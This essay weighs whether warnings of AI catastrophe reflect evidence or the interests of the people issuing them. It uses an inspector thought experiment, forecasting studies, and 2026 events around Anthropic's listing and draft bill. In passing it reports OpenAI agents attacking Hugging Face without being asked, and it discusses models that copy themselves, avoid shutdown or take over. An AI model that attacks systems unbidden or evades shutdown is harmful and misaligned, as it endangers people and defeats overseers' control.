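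Another inspector, who owns a repair business, warns about 90 of the cracked dams but also about 540 of the sound ones, so she is only 1.5 times as likely to warn about a cracked dam as about a sound one. Only 90 of her 630 warnings are correct, so a dam she warns about has about a 14 percent chance of being cracked. If she warned about every dam she visited, the ratio would be 1 and her warnings would leave the chance at 10 percent.

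Suppose the people living below a dam hear her warning and take her for a disinterested inspector, then later learn about her repair business. Their estimate of the chance that the dam is cracked should fall from 47 percent to 14, which is still above the 10 percent they started with. Learning of her interest removes most of the support her warning gave, but it is not evidence that the dam is sound, even though such a large fall can feel like it. Her warning could push the estimate below 10 percent only if she warned about sound dams more often than cracked ones, and a wish to sell repairs gives her no reason to do that.

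The same holds for warnings about AI. A person who learns that a company gains from its warnings should go back to roughly what he would have thought without them. To conclude that AI is safe, he needs further evidence.

An interest can also make a warning more credible. Suppose a third inspector works for the company that owns the dams and will lose his contract if he causes trouble. He warns about 40 of the 100 cracked dams and 9 of the 900 sound ones. He is therefore 40 times more likely to warn about a cracked dam than a sound one, and his warning raises the chance of a crack to 40 in 49, or about 82 percent. His reassurance is much weaker evidence. He passes 60 cracked dams and 891 sound ones, so a dam he has passed still has about a 6 percent chance of being cracked, compared with about 2 percent for a dam the disinterested inspector has passed.

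| Inspector | Warnings about 100 cracked dams | Warnings about 900 sound dams | Chance of a crack after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stake | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Owns a repair business | 90 | 540 | 14% |
| Warns about every dam | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Works for the dams' owner | 40 | 9 | 82% |

A researcher who gives up valuable shares in an AI company to warn the public resembles the owner's inspector. But she may also gain admirers, a book contract or a post at a nonprofit, so a listener has to know whether the warning serves her interests on balance. People dispute whether such warnings serve the interests of AI company heads, because a warning can both advertise a product and invite regulation.

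The number of independent witnesses also matters. If ten inspectors examined the same dam independently and each gave a warning with a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, the chance of a crack would rise above 85 percent. If all ten were repeating what the head office of one repair company had told them, they would count as a single witness and the chance would be 14 percent. Critics who attribute a whole field's opinion to money or a shared culture are often claiming that a list of several hundred names contains far fewer independent judgements than it appears to.

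### Arguments that anyone can check

These calculations apply to a speaker's testimony. If the inspector with the repair business publishes a photograph of the crack and says where she took it, anyone can check whether the crack is there, regardless of her interest in repairs. That interest may still have influenced which dams she photographed.

Warnings about AI usually combine claims people can check with claims they have to take on trust. A reader can examine each step of the argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to preserve itself, whoever makes the argument. But when a company head says he has seen frightening things in the laboratory, readers have to take his word for it. Outsiders may be able to repeat a published safety test on a released model, but they can't see which tests the company ran and left out. A critic should separate these claims before discussing anybody's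 motives, because motives bear only on the claims that rest on trust.

Many people have to take most claims about AI safety on trust. Few legislators, for example, can repeat a test of an AI model or judge whether an argument about machine goals is sound, so they have good reason to ask about the interests of the people they rely on.

### Values that set the standard of evidence

Some conduct that looks like bias is a reasonable response to the stakes. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner observed that people should demand more evidence before declaring that a drug contains a safe level of a toxic ingredient than before declaring a batch of belt buckles free of defects, because a mistake about the drug would do more harm. The philosopher Heather Douglas built on this idea by distinguishing two roles that values can play in science. Values play an indirect role when they influence how much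 evidence is enough to accept a claim, and a direct role when they serve as reasons to accept it (Elliott 2011, *Direct and Indirect Roles for Values in Science*). Douglas thinks that ethical and political values may properly influence scientific reasoning in the indirect role but should only rarely play the direct one.

In the dam example, the estimated chance of a crack is 14 percent. A town council that considers a flood 20 times as bad as a needless evacuation should evacuate once the chance exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. A council that considers them equally bad should wait until the chance exceeds 50 percent. The two councils can therefore accept the same estimate and make different decisions without either misreading the evidence. But a councillor would be using her values in place of evidence if she raised the estimate to 60 percent because she wanted an evacuation, or lowered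 it to 2 percent to protect the tourist season.

A researcher who says that even a small chance of extinction justifies strict rules is using her values to set a standard of evidence. If she thought extinction more likely because that belief helps to get strict rules passed, her values would be replacing evidence. An opponent of the rules would make the same mistake by thinking extinction less likely because the rules would be unwelcome. Critics who show that safety researchers' ethics or politics affect their recommendations still have to show whether those values are setting the standard of evidence or replacing evidence.

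Elliott doubts that they can usually do so. A scientist accused of treating a value as evidence can reply that she accepts the theory only as a basis for action, that she applied a different standard of proof, or that the value made no difference. She may be sincere, because people have little insight into how they form beliefs. Elliott borrows an example from the philosopher John Heil, in which a child learns to see evidence against his friends "in a special light" and so becomes slow to think ill of them. The child may be demanding more proof, or each piece of evidence may seem weaker to him than it is, and he probably couldn't say which.

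Elliott also objects that Douglas's rule needs a moral defence. Douglas wants scientists to consider the harm they might do by being wrong. Elliott asks why they should not also consider the good they might do by being right. If they did, the line between the two roles would lose its importance. But his question is about what scientists should accept as a basis for action. Even if he is right, wanting strict rules would not make extinction more probable.

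One practical remedy is to ask people separately how likely a catastrophe is and what governments should do about it. People who differ only in the standard of evidence they require should then give similar probabilities. When researchers have asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe, the answers have differed enormously.

### What researchers have found about the disagreement

In April and May 2023, 22 people who disagreed about AI spent eight weeks trying to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes this adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together on the question that divides them. The sceptical group consisted of nine "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and two experts on AI or its risks. The concerned group consisted of eleven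 such experts.

At the start, the median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10 percent, and the median concerned participant put it at 25 percent. By the end the figures were 0.12 and 20 percent, and many participants attributed their changes of mind to something other than the project's arguments. Laziness and misunderstanding don't seem to explain the gap, because the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

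The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer to one of the top cruxes would close only about 5 percent of the gap on average, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the two participants it used for the calculation. Most of the disagreement was therefore about something that none of the near-term questions covered.

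Part of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic not until 2450. Their estimates of the chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years were fairly similar, at 40 percent for the concerned group and 30 percent for the sceptics. The groups also started from different assumptions. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants thought of the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

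This is reasonable evidence that the two sides disagreed in good faith, but weak evidence about why they disagreed. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project and has since become Coefficient Giving, suggested members for the concerned group, as did people in the wider effective altruism movement. Members of that group may therefore have shared friends, funders and reading as well as a view of AI, and a group of eleven is too small to separate these influences. The institute itself raised the possibility that motives other than truth-seeking played a part. It also found that one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds, which is a reason to suspect that the participants' views were not fully independent.

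Scholars in other fields also fail to converge, so the failure is not in itself suspicious. When researchers asked participants in adversarial collaborations whether anyone had changed their beliefs, about 34 percent said yes, 24 percent said no, and 41 percent said it was complicated, according to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*.

A much larger body of argument comes from the Lex Fridman podcast, on which many AI researchers and executives have appeared. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down what guests said about AI in 493 episodes from 2018 to March 2026. For each conclusion, the models listed the premises behind it, including unstated ones, and sorted them into present facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these chains of reasoning and had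 no reservations about 196.

The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for the root of each conflict, a disagreement that would remain even if the others were resolved. About 40 percent of these root disagreements were about causal claims, 26 percent about forecasts, 19 percent about present facts, and only 11 percent about values. One comparison paired the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger is overstated, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control a superintelligent machine indefinitely. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks attacks by other AI systems much as a spam filter blocks junk mail.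 Yampolskiy replies that nobody has kept complex software free of bugs forever, and that humanity might not recover from a single failure.

These results make it less plausible that the two sides differ mainly because they care about different things. They leave open whether interests influence their views, and Koçak and colleagues say they make no claims about speakers' motives. Forecasts and causal claims about future machines leave a lot of room for judgement, so an executive who wants his company to succeed could sincerely come to find gradual progress more plausible. The models would record his view as an ordinary forecast.

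People may also disagree because some know more than others. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI and found two clusters of opinion. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool that its owners can always turn off, while people in the other see advanced AI as an agent that will develop drives of its own. Only 21 percent of respondents said they were well or fairly well acquainted with "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the argument about self-preservation. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than people, 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

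Field suggests that unfamiliarity explains some of the scepticism. That may be true, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers, while those who find the subject silly soon stop. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of only 0.23 with rejecting the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, which is about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Field also gave each respondent one of four short readings on AI, most of them warnings, and their opinions hardly changed. A few pages are a weak test of what a year of study might do, but this result doesn't support the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments. Sceptics could make a similar complaint about the most concerned respondents, who knew slightly less about machine learning.

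The survey is weaker evidence about interests. Safety researchers disagreed most strongly with the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Safety researchers' livelihoods could explain their answers, but so could their reading, or the fears that led them into the field. The survey also included very few safety researchers, and most came from the fellowship programme that supported it. The industry average fits poorly with the view that the industry as a whole profits from alarm, though the difference between industry and academia is too small to be strong evidence.

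The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* compares professions more directly, using a panel of more than 300 experts surveyed regularly since June 2025. It compares how quickly computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry expect AI to progress. Of 408 comparisons between groups, only 32 showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. If working in the industry led people to exaggerate what AI will do, the industry group should have predicted faster progress than the others, but it didn't do so systematically. However, only 20 of the group's 76 members worked for one of five leading AI companies, so the group average could have hidden a bias confined to those companies.

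The heads of the leading companies predicted much faster progress than the panel. A critic might attribute this to salesmanship, but the company heads may also have known more than the panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress up to mid-2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. In May and June 2026, the panel's median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. Some disagreements about danger may therefore be disagreements about how fast AI will progress. That can't explain all of them, because the two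 groups in the 2023 project gave the same odds of powerful AI by 2100 and still differed more than a hundredfold about the risk.

### What would point to interest

People with different starting assumptions, or priors, can keep disagreeing even when their interests play no part. Suppose the two groups start from their original estimates of 0.1 percent and 25 percent, and both learn something that is eight times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The sceptic should move to about 0.8 percent and the concerned person to about 73 percent. Both have responded correctly to the evidence, yet the gap between them has nearly tripled in percentage points. If priors are the cause of a disagreement, the same news should move both people in the same direction and change their odds by the same factor. Different priors do not explain why a person would move only when the news suits him.

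If lack of knowledge causes the gap, teaching should narrow it. The proper test would be to assign sceptics at random to a serious course on AI risk, and perhaps worried people to one on machine learning, then compare them with people who took neither.

A worldview should affect what people think about other subjects too. In the 2023 project, concerned participants gave more weight than sceptics to theoretical arguments with many steps. A reader who commented on the institute's summary asked whether they trust such arguments in general or only when the subject is AI. Someone who finds long chains of reasoning equally persuasive about economics or nuclear war is consistent, even if mistaken, but someone who accepts them only where they support his own field is making an exception that an interest might explain.

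If an interest is shaping people's estimates of the danger, those estimates should vary with their stake in a company, especially on questions that affect the value of that stake. A useful study would ask current employees, former employees and outsiders with similar training for anonymous estimates, and reward accuracy on questions whose answers can be checked later. If employees gave the same answers as everyone else in private but different ones in public, their interests would be affecting what they say rather than what they believe.

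In the institute's 2022 tournament, the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, which looks like a sign of biased reasoning. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think this pattern fits people who look for confirming evidence when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. It also fits people who sincerely expect the danger to come from machines that nobody has built yet. Later forecasts should help to distinguish these explanations. If the believers raise their short-range forecasts as the dates they feared approach, they are risking their reputations. If they keep postponing the dates without saying what they have learned, the suspicion of bias gets stronger. Neither outcome would show that money caused the bias, since people can become attached to a belief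 without a financial incentive.

Disagreement within AI safety research is harder to interpret. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports interviews with 17 experts in 2023 and early 2024, who were more divided than an outsider might expect. Seven accepted, to some degree, the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. McLean deliberately sought a variety of opinions, so the proportions are weak evidence about the field as a whole, but donors and employers were evidently not imposing one detailed doctrine. All 17 took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. If interests or hiring have shaped the field's opinions, they have most likely influenced that shared assumption. Testing this would require interviewing people who left the field or decided not to join.

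## Do warnings of catastrophe serve the companies that issue them?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, supported him. In a post that Salon quotes, Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

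A few days later Anthropic's chief executive joined in. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow down because AI had begun to help build its own successors and because, that summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed itself only to letting in the evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry should slow down.

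Anthropic began trading publicly on 19 November, about ten weeks after its leader had warned of disaster, and many people suspected a connection. The company had filed draft papers for the listing in June (Anthropic, 2026). According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026), the listing raised $81 billion, more than any before it, and each of the company's seven co-founders now holds shares worth over $20 billion.

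### Warnings as advertising

Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), calls the warnings "criti-hype", a term Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". If a machine could destroy humanity, it must be extraordinarily powerful, so people who warn about it also advertise it. Seymour says he doesn't doubt Coxon and Hubinger's good faith, but he thinks the fear is useful because it gives companies a reason to keep building. If conscientious people stopped, the argument goes, worse people would get there first.

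Seymour also argues that the warnings are wrong. He says that a large language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does, and that researchers describe regularities in its output as "goals" and then treat the description as a cause. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026) summarises how he applies this to the Hugging Face attack. He argues that OpenAI's agents did what people had set them up to do, because the company had given them tools and relaxed their restrictions for a test.

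The rest of Seymour's case depends on whether the danger is real, which is an ordinary disagreement about evidence. If it is real, people have an obvious reason to warn about it, and advertising isn't needed to explain why they do. Seymour's argument about goals doesn't settle the question, because a program can do a great deal of damage without wanting anything. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did the same harm whether or not they had an inner life.

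Philip Ball, writing in *Prospect*, is more concerned with who gets believed. He argues that technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and now seem to believe it themselves. When the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only reply "Wow." Ball wants journalists to ask where such figures come from and to consult a wider range of experts. His criticism of the framing and the deference would hold even if every speaker were sincere.

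*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) makes a harsher accusation. It compares the fear of AI to a moral panic, a sociologist's term for public outrage out of proportion to the harm. Politicians and newspapers usually lead such panics against a despised group, but Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the AI industry's own leaders cultivate this one, because saying that a technology can destroy civilisation "implicitly certifies its immense power". The panic's usefulness to these leaders can't establish that they cultivate it intentionally.

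The best example of a warning that sells something concerns a threat less severe than human extinction. Salon reports that Altman warned energy utilities about AI attacks on the power grid while pitching them OpenAI products that might prevent outages. A utility can buy protection from a cyberattack, but it is harder to see what a customer who fears extinction would buy from the company that might cause it.

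### Warnings as a bid for regulation

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been President Trump's AI czar, suspected the companies of wanting to write their own rules. In a reply to Amodei quoted by Townhall, he told the companies to stop pretending they needed a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also denied that METR, Amodei's suggested evaluator, was independent, calling it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". If the companies insisted on their own regulatory framework, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

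The conservative commentator Erick Erickson, whose column in Townhall carries these quotations, also argues that a large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of an audit but a start-up cannot. He then points to funding ties. The first three accounts to spread Coxon's post belonged to people whose groups receive grants through a fund that directs the giving of Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic. Coxon himself had a scholarship in 2022 from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, another early investor. Erickson concludes that Anthropic's owners are paying for the movement that demands its regulation. He says that he asked Claude, Anthropic's own model, to connect the evidence, and that it wrote nearly all of the column.

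These links are worth knowing about, but they fit another explanation equally well. A rich man who fears AI might, because of that fear, both fund people who warn about it and invest in the company he considers most careful. The word "owners" is also an exaggeration, since Google and Amazon are among Anthropic's largest shareholders. Erickson reports that 76 percent of a sample of accounts that reposted Coxon were foreign, but X has users all over the world, and the figure means little without the usual foreign share for a popular post.

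His suspicion that somebody organised the publicity is better supported. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive about Coxon 18 minutes before Coxon posted. The organiser may have been Daniel Kokotajlo rather than Anthropic. Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads an AI safety advocacy group, told the Associated Press that he had counselled Coxon before the resignation.

That interview comes from the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (27 September 2026). The reporter, Garance Burke, asked analysts and former government evaluators what the companies had to gain. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thought they wanted to please investors before their listings and the November elections. He said that looking like the safest bet could win them money and computing deals that smaller competitors would miss out on. Sarah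 Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk drew attention away from harms such as the military use of AI, an accusation that has its own body of evidence.

Conrad Stosz used to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal agency that tests AI models. He pointed out that the companies were proposing to set the terms of their own audits and choose the auditors, rather than asking for more oversight from the agency. He had little to gain by saying so, because he now works for Transluce, one of the private evaluators that might be hired for those audits.

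Even Kokotajlo, who is deeply afraid of AI, said that the companies' talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect this political will" instead of using it. So someone can think the companies' warnings serve their interests without doubting the danger.

Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused the training of its most advanced models. Burke's interviewees know the industry well, but they mostly offered informed readings of the companies' incentives. Evidence of an incentive shows that a company would benefit, which is only the first step of a functional explanation.

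### Would people give these warnings anyway?

The best-known reply to these accusations is *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, published in October (Alexander, 2026). Alexander calls all of them "clearly false" and gives three reasons: experts outside the companies are just as worried, the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb".

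To support the first reason, Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and 72 percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

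The survey is strong evidence against the idea that only people with something to sell are worried. It also weakens Ball's suggestion that journalists would hear calmer opinions if they consulted a wider range of experts, at least if those experts are AI researchers. However, researchers who care about the subject may have been more willing to answer. The question also covered disempowerment as well as extinction, so the answers can't be compared directly with Hubinger's figure for extinction alone.

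Alexander also claims more than the survey shows. To show that outsiders are *just as* worried, someone would have to ask company staff the same question. Field's small survey included both groups and found people in industry no more worried than academics, which gives his claim some support. But equal averages could still hide an effect of owning shares, because people choose where they work. Suppose frightened researchers join AI companies to make the technology safer, and owning shares then makes them less frightened. The averages inside and outside might match even though the shares had changed many people's minds. Nobody could detect this without questioning the same people before and after they joined.

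The survey also doesn't explain why the warnings became so prominent in September 2026. It was two years old by then, and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had given similar warnings in 2014. Even if companies have little influence on why researchers are worried, they could still greatly influence which worried people the public hears from.

Alexander's second reason depends on dates, and the dates support it well in Amodei's case. A record from October 2013 shows him debating the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about it. Amodei did not work in technology then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In a 2017 podcast, while employed at OpenAI, he worried that competing companies would neglect safety and hoped they could learn to cooperate.

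Amodei also acted on this worry in private. Alexander quotes a *New Yorker* account of how, in 2017, Amodei hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that AI companies form a coalition and coordinate with an international body. Hedley recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help them raise money and win. If the warnings had been a sales technique, Brockman should have been the first to see their value, since he was preoccupied with raising money.

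These records all but rule out the accusation that Amodei invented his fear to sell shares, but his interests may still have influenced his later judgements, which have changed. In his September essay he says that slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. He now thinks it makes sense because current models can teach researchers a lot about alignment. That argument is reasonable, but Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was by then ahead of its rivals, and the leading company loses least if everyone slows down. If Amodei still wants limits after a rival overtakes Anthropic, there will be much less reason to suspect that self-interest changed his mind.

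Self-selection also matters. In 2013 a person who feared superintelligence could conclude that nobody should build it, or that careful people should build it first. Only those who reached the second conclusion went on to run AI companies. Company leaders therefore tell the public that they both fear AI and believe in building it, and investors have put billions of dollars behind that position. Even if each leader came to it honestly, the money would explain why it has so much more power behind it than the view that nobody should build the technology.

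Some people risked or gave up money to warn of catastrophe. According to Alexander, Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander thinks that Coxon probably gave up millions too, though Coxon had worked at Anthropic for no more than four months. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster. These sacrifices make the warnings more credible, as it does when the inspector risks his contract with the dams' owner, but a company may still benefit from the warnings. The Associated Press found that Anthropic and OpenAI treated Coxon's post as a chance to present themselves as cautious.

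Coxon's statements are nevertheless hard to reconcile with the idea that safety advocates promote the companies. He accused his own employer of racing towards superintelligence about ten weeks before it sold its shares, and in October other safety advocates attacked the company over a bill it had drafted. People promoting the company would be unlikely to attack it so soon before the sale.

### Do the warnings pay?

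Alexander's third reason, that such a plot would be dumb, is the weakest, because executives do sometimes follow dumb plans. It also counts only against deliberate plots, and a belief that benefits companies can spread without one. The useful part of Alexander's argument is the question of whether warnings hurt the companies that issue them, and the evidence on that is mixed.

The political damage to the companies was large. Within days of Coxon's post, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create a cabinet-level agency for AI. Mowshowitz cites a national poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development. The technology critic Brian Merchant doesn't believe that AI will exterminate anyone, but he writes in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (2026) that the fear such warnings raise may strengthen the movement against large technology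 companies.

A warning could repel voters and still attract investors, but the prices investors were willing to pay don't show that it did. A private financing in May valued Anthropic at $965 billion. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), prospective buyers thought it was worth up to $2 trillion in early October, soon after the warnings. They cut this to at most $1.5 trillion when the company briefed them on its finances, and to about $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell. Seymour's account could explain the rise before October, but so could the company's revenue, which was growing by nearly half in a single quarter. *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) lists doomsday warnings among the things that made investors uneasy. Now that the shares trade every day, anyone can check how the price moves in the hours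 after a warning.

If the danger of AI were a selling point, Anthropic should have emphasized it when selling shares. Its prospectus says that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks. SpaceX, which owns an AI company and listed in June, devoted 38 pages to them. But companies must disclose their risks when they sell shares, and in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, an expert on listings, notes that companies going public commonly list a great many. Anthropic would have written much the same pages whether it wanted to impress investors or prevent lawsuits.

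Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who himself worries about extinction, found in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentions existential risk only briefly in its prospectus, plays the danger down a good deal and tries to sound like a normal business. Anthropic advertises the power of AI directly. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, drawing on a draft that Reuters had seen, reports the company's argument that AI could change the economy more than industrialisation, electricity and the internet did. Anthropic can therefore tell investors how powerful AI could be without invoking human extinction.

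One passage does support Seymour. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic presents the share sale itself as a step towards reducing the risks of AI. This makes the danger a reason to give the company money, which is the purpose Seymour said it served.

Mowshowitz also argues from how companies treat their staff. Palisade Research, a safety organisation, interviewed people from AI companies about existential risk, and most participants had already left those companies. Mowshowitz says that current employees feel pressure not to discuss the subject and sometimes lack permission, especially at Anthropic. A company that profited from alarm would want its staff to raise it. However, several researchers spoke up in September without leaving their jobs, and Seymour believes that Hubinger had official approval. Companies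 may encourage warnings that lead people to trust them but discourage those that lead to demands to shut them down. Internal rules on what staff may publish would show whether this is so.

This evidence gives little support to the claim that companies talk about extinction to sell their products. It leaves room for a narrower version of Seymour's claim, that companies benefit from the belief that the danger is a reason for careful companies to keep building. Amodei has held some form of this belief since the beginning of Anthropic, and the company raised money on it in November. Anthropic's conduct also gives critics a reason to question it. Amodei writes in his essay that companies must pursue self-improving AI "very carefully, if at all", yet Mowshowitz found in the prospectus that Anthropic's core plan is to achieve it and that the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Anthropic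 has also said that safety work used about 6 percent of its computing power for AI research in a sample week in July. None of this proves that the belief in careful builders is ideological, and it may even be correct. But the company's income depends on it, so critics would do better to examine that belief than the fear of extinction.

### What Anthropic asked Congress for

Lobbying is a better guide to a company's wishes than speeches, because a company has to write down the rules it wants. In October 2026 the news site Politico revealed that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describe the bill's contents, which can be compared with what the company had said in public.

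| Subject | In public | In the draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| **State laws** | In June Anthropic wrote that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there is a strong federal law. | Federal law would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. |
| **Speed** | In September Amodei called for slower progress, with limits that companies agree on and government help in agreeing them. | The draft leaves out ideas from the essay that the company says are too new to put into legal language. |
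| **Evaluators** | Amodei promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. | Registered evaluators would review each company regularly. The company could pay them, but not according to the result. |
| **Blocking a model** | Anthropic wanted the government to be able to stop dangerous uses of the most powerful models. | Only the Commerce Department could act, through a federal judge, and only against an imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 people killed or seriously injured. |

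The draft bill fits badly with Erickson's version of capture. Anthropic based it on a framework that would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI income exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research spending exceeds $1 billion, so a start-up would not have to pay for an audit. Erickson also complained that Amodei's essay does not mention liability, which would cost Anthropic money. But Anthony Cimino, who heads Anthropic's federal affairs team, says the draft preserves the states' common law on liability. Mowshowitz quotes his defence at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

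Rolfes thinks a reputation for safety wins deals directly, so the competitive advantage he describes doesn't depend on law. Nvidia and Google did help lead a $26 billion private investment in Anthropic alongside the listing. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had complained in September about excessive alarm over AI, so his company is very unlikely to have invested because the warnings impressed him.

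Erickson may be right that the rules would burden Meta, a large rival that releases its models openly. That would benefit Anthropic, but nobody has shown that this benefit influenced the draft.

Safety advocates, by contrast, attacked the draft as too weak. Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought that Anthropic was more afraid of having rules enforced against it than of a government unable to enforce rules against anyone. He accused its policy team of putting business interests before safety. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was milder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable". He preferred its provisions on auditors' access to those in the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House of Representatives, but found the draft weaker than that bill on the government's power to make rules and to shut models down in an emergency.

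Bullock also offered an innocent explanation for the weakness. Those are the powers a president could most easily abuse against a company he disliked, and Anthropic had reason to worry about that. The Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and in June had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. A company that feared unfair treatment might write the same clause as one that feared regulation, but only the first would accept strong emergency powers that came with good protection against abuse.

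Cimino agreed that parts of the draft needed improvement and promised to revise the section on state laws. He also said that Congress might pass nothing without some limit on the states. He may be right, and companies often ask for less than they want. But Amodei had said in September that the stakes were too high for slowing down to be an empty exercise, and a month later his company asked for less than a compromise bill already under consideration.

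### Capture through weak rules

"Regulatory capture" refers to two opposite accusations in this dispute. Sacks and Erickson think the companies want heavy rules that will crush their competitors. Stosz, Kokotajlo and Mowshowitz worry that the companies will get light rules that leave them in charge. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, argues from the left that regulation is needed but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it. Karpf is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine, but he still asks why an industry should police itself, an objection that doesn't depend on whether Amodei is sincere.

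Researchers have worried for longer about light rules. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in 2024 about how companies influence policy. The experts mainly feared that capture would leave AI with no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influence over which problems governments take up), and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Such interviews can help identify which forms of influence to investigate, but they can't show how often companies succeed. The experts were also describing a time before AI companies had begun to ask for a slowdown.

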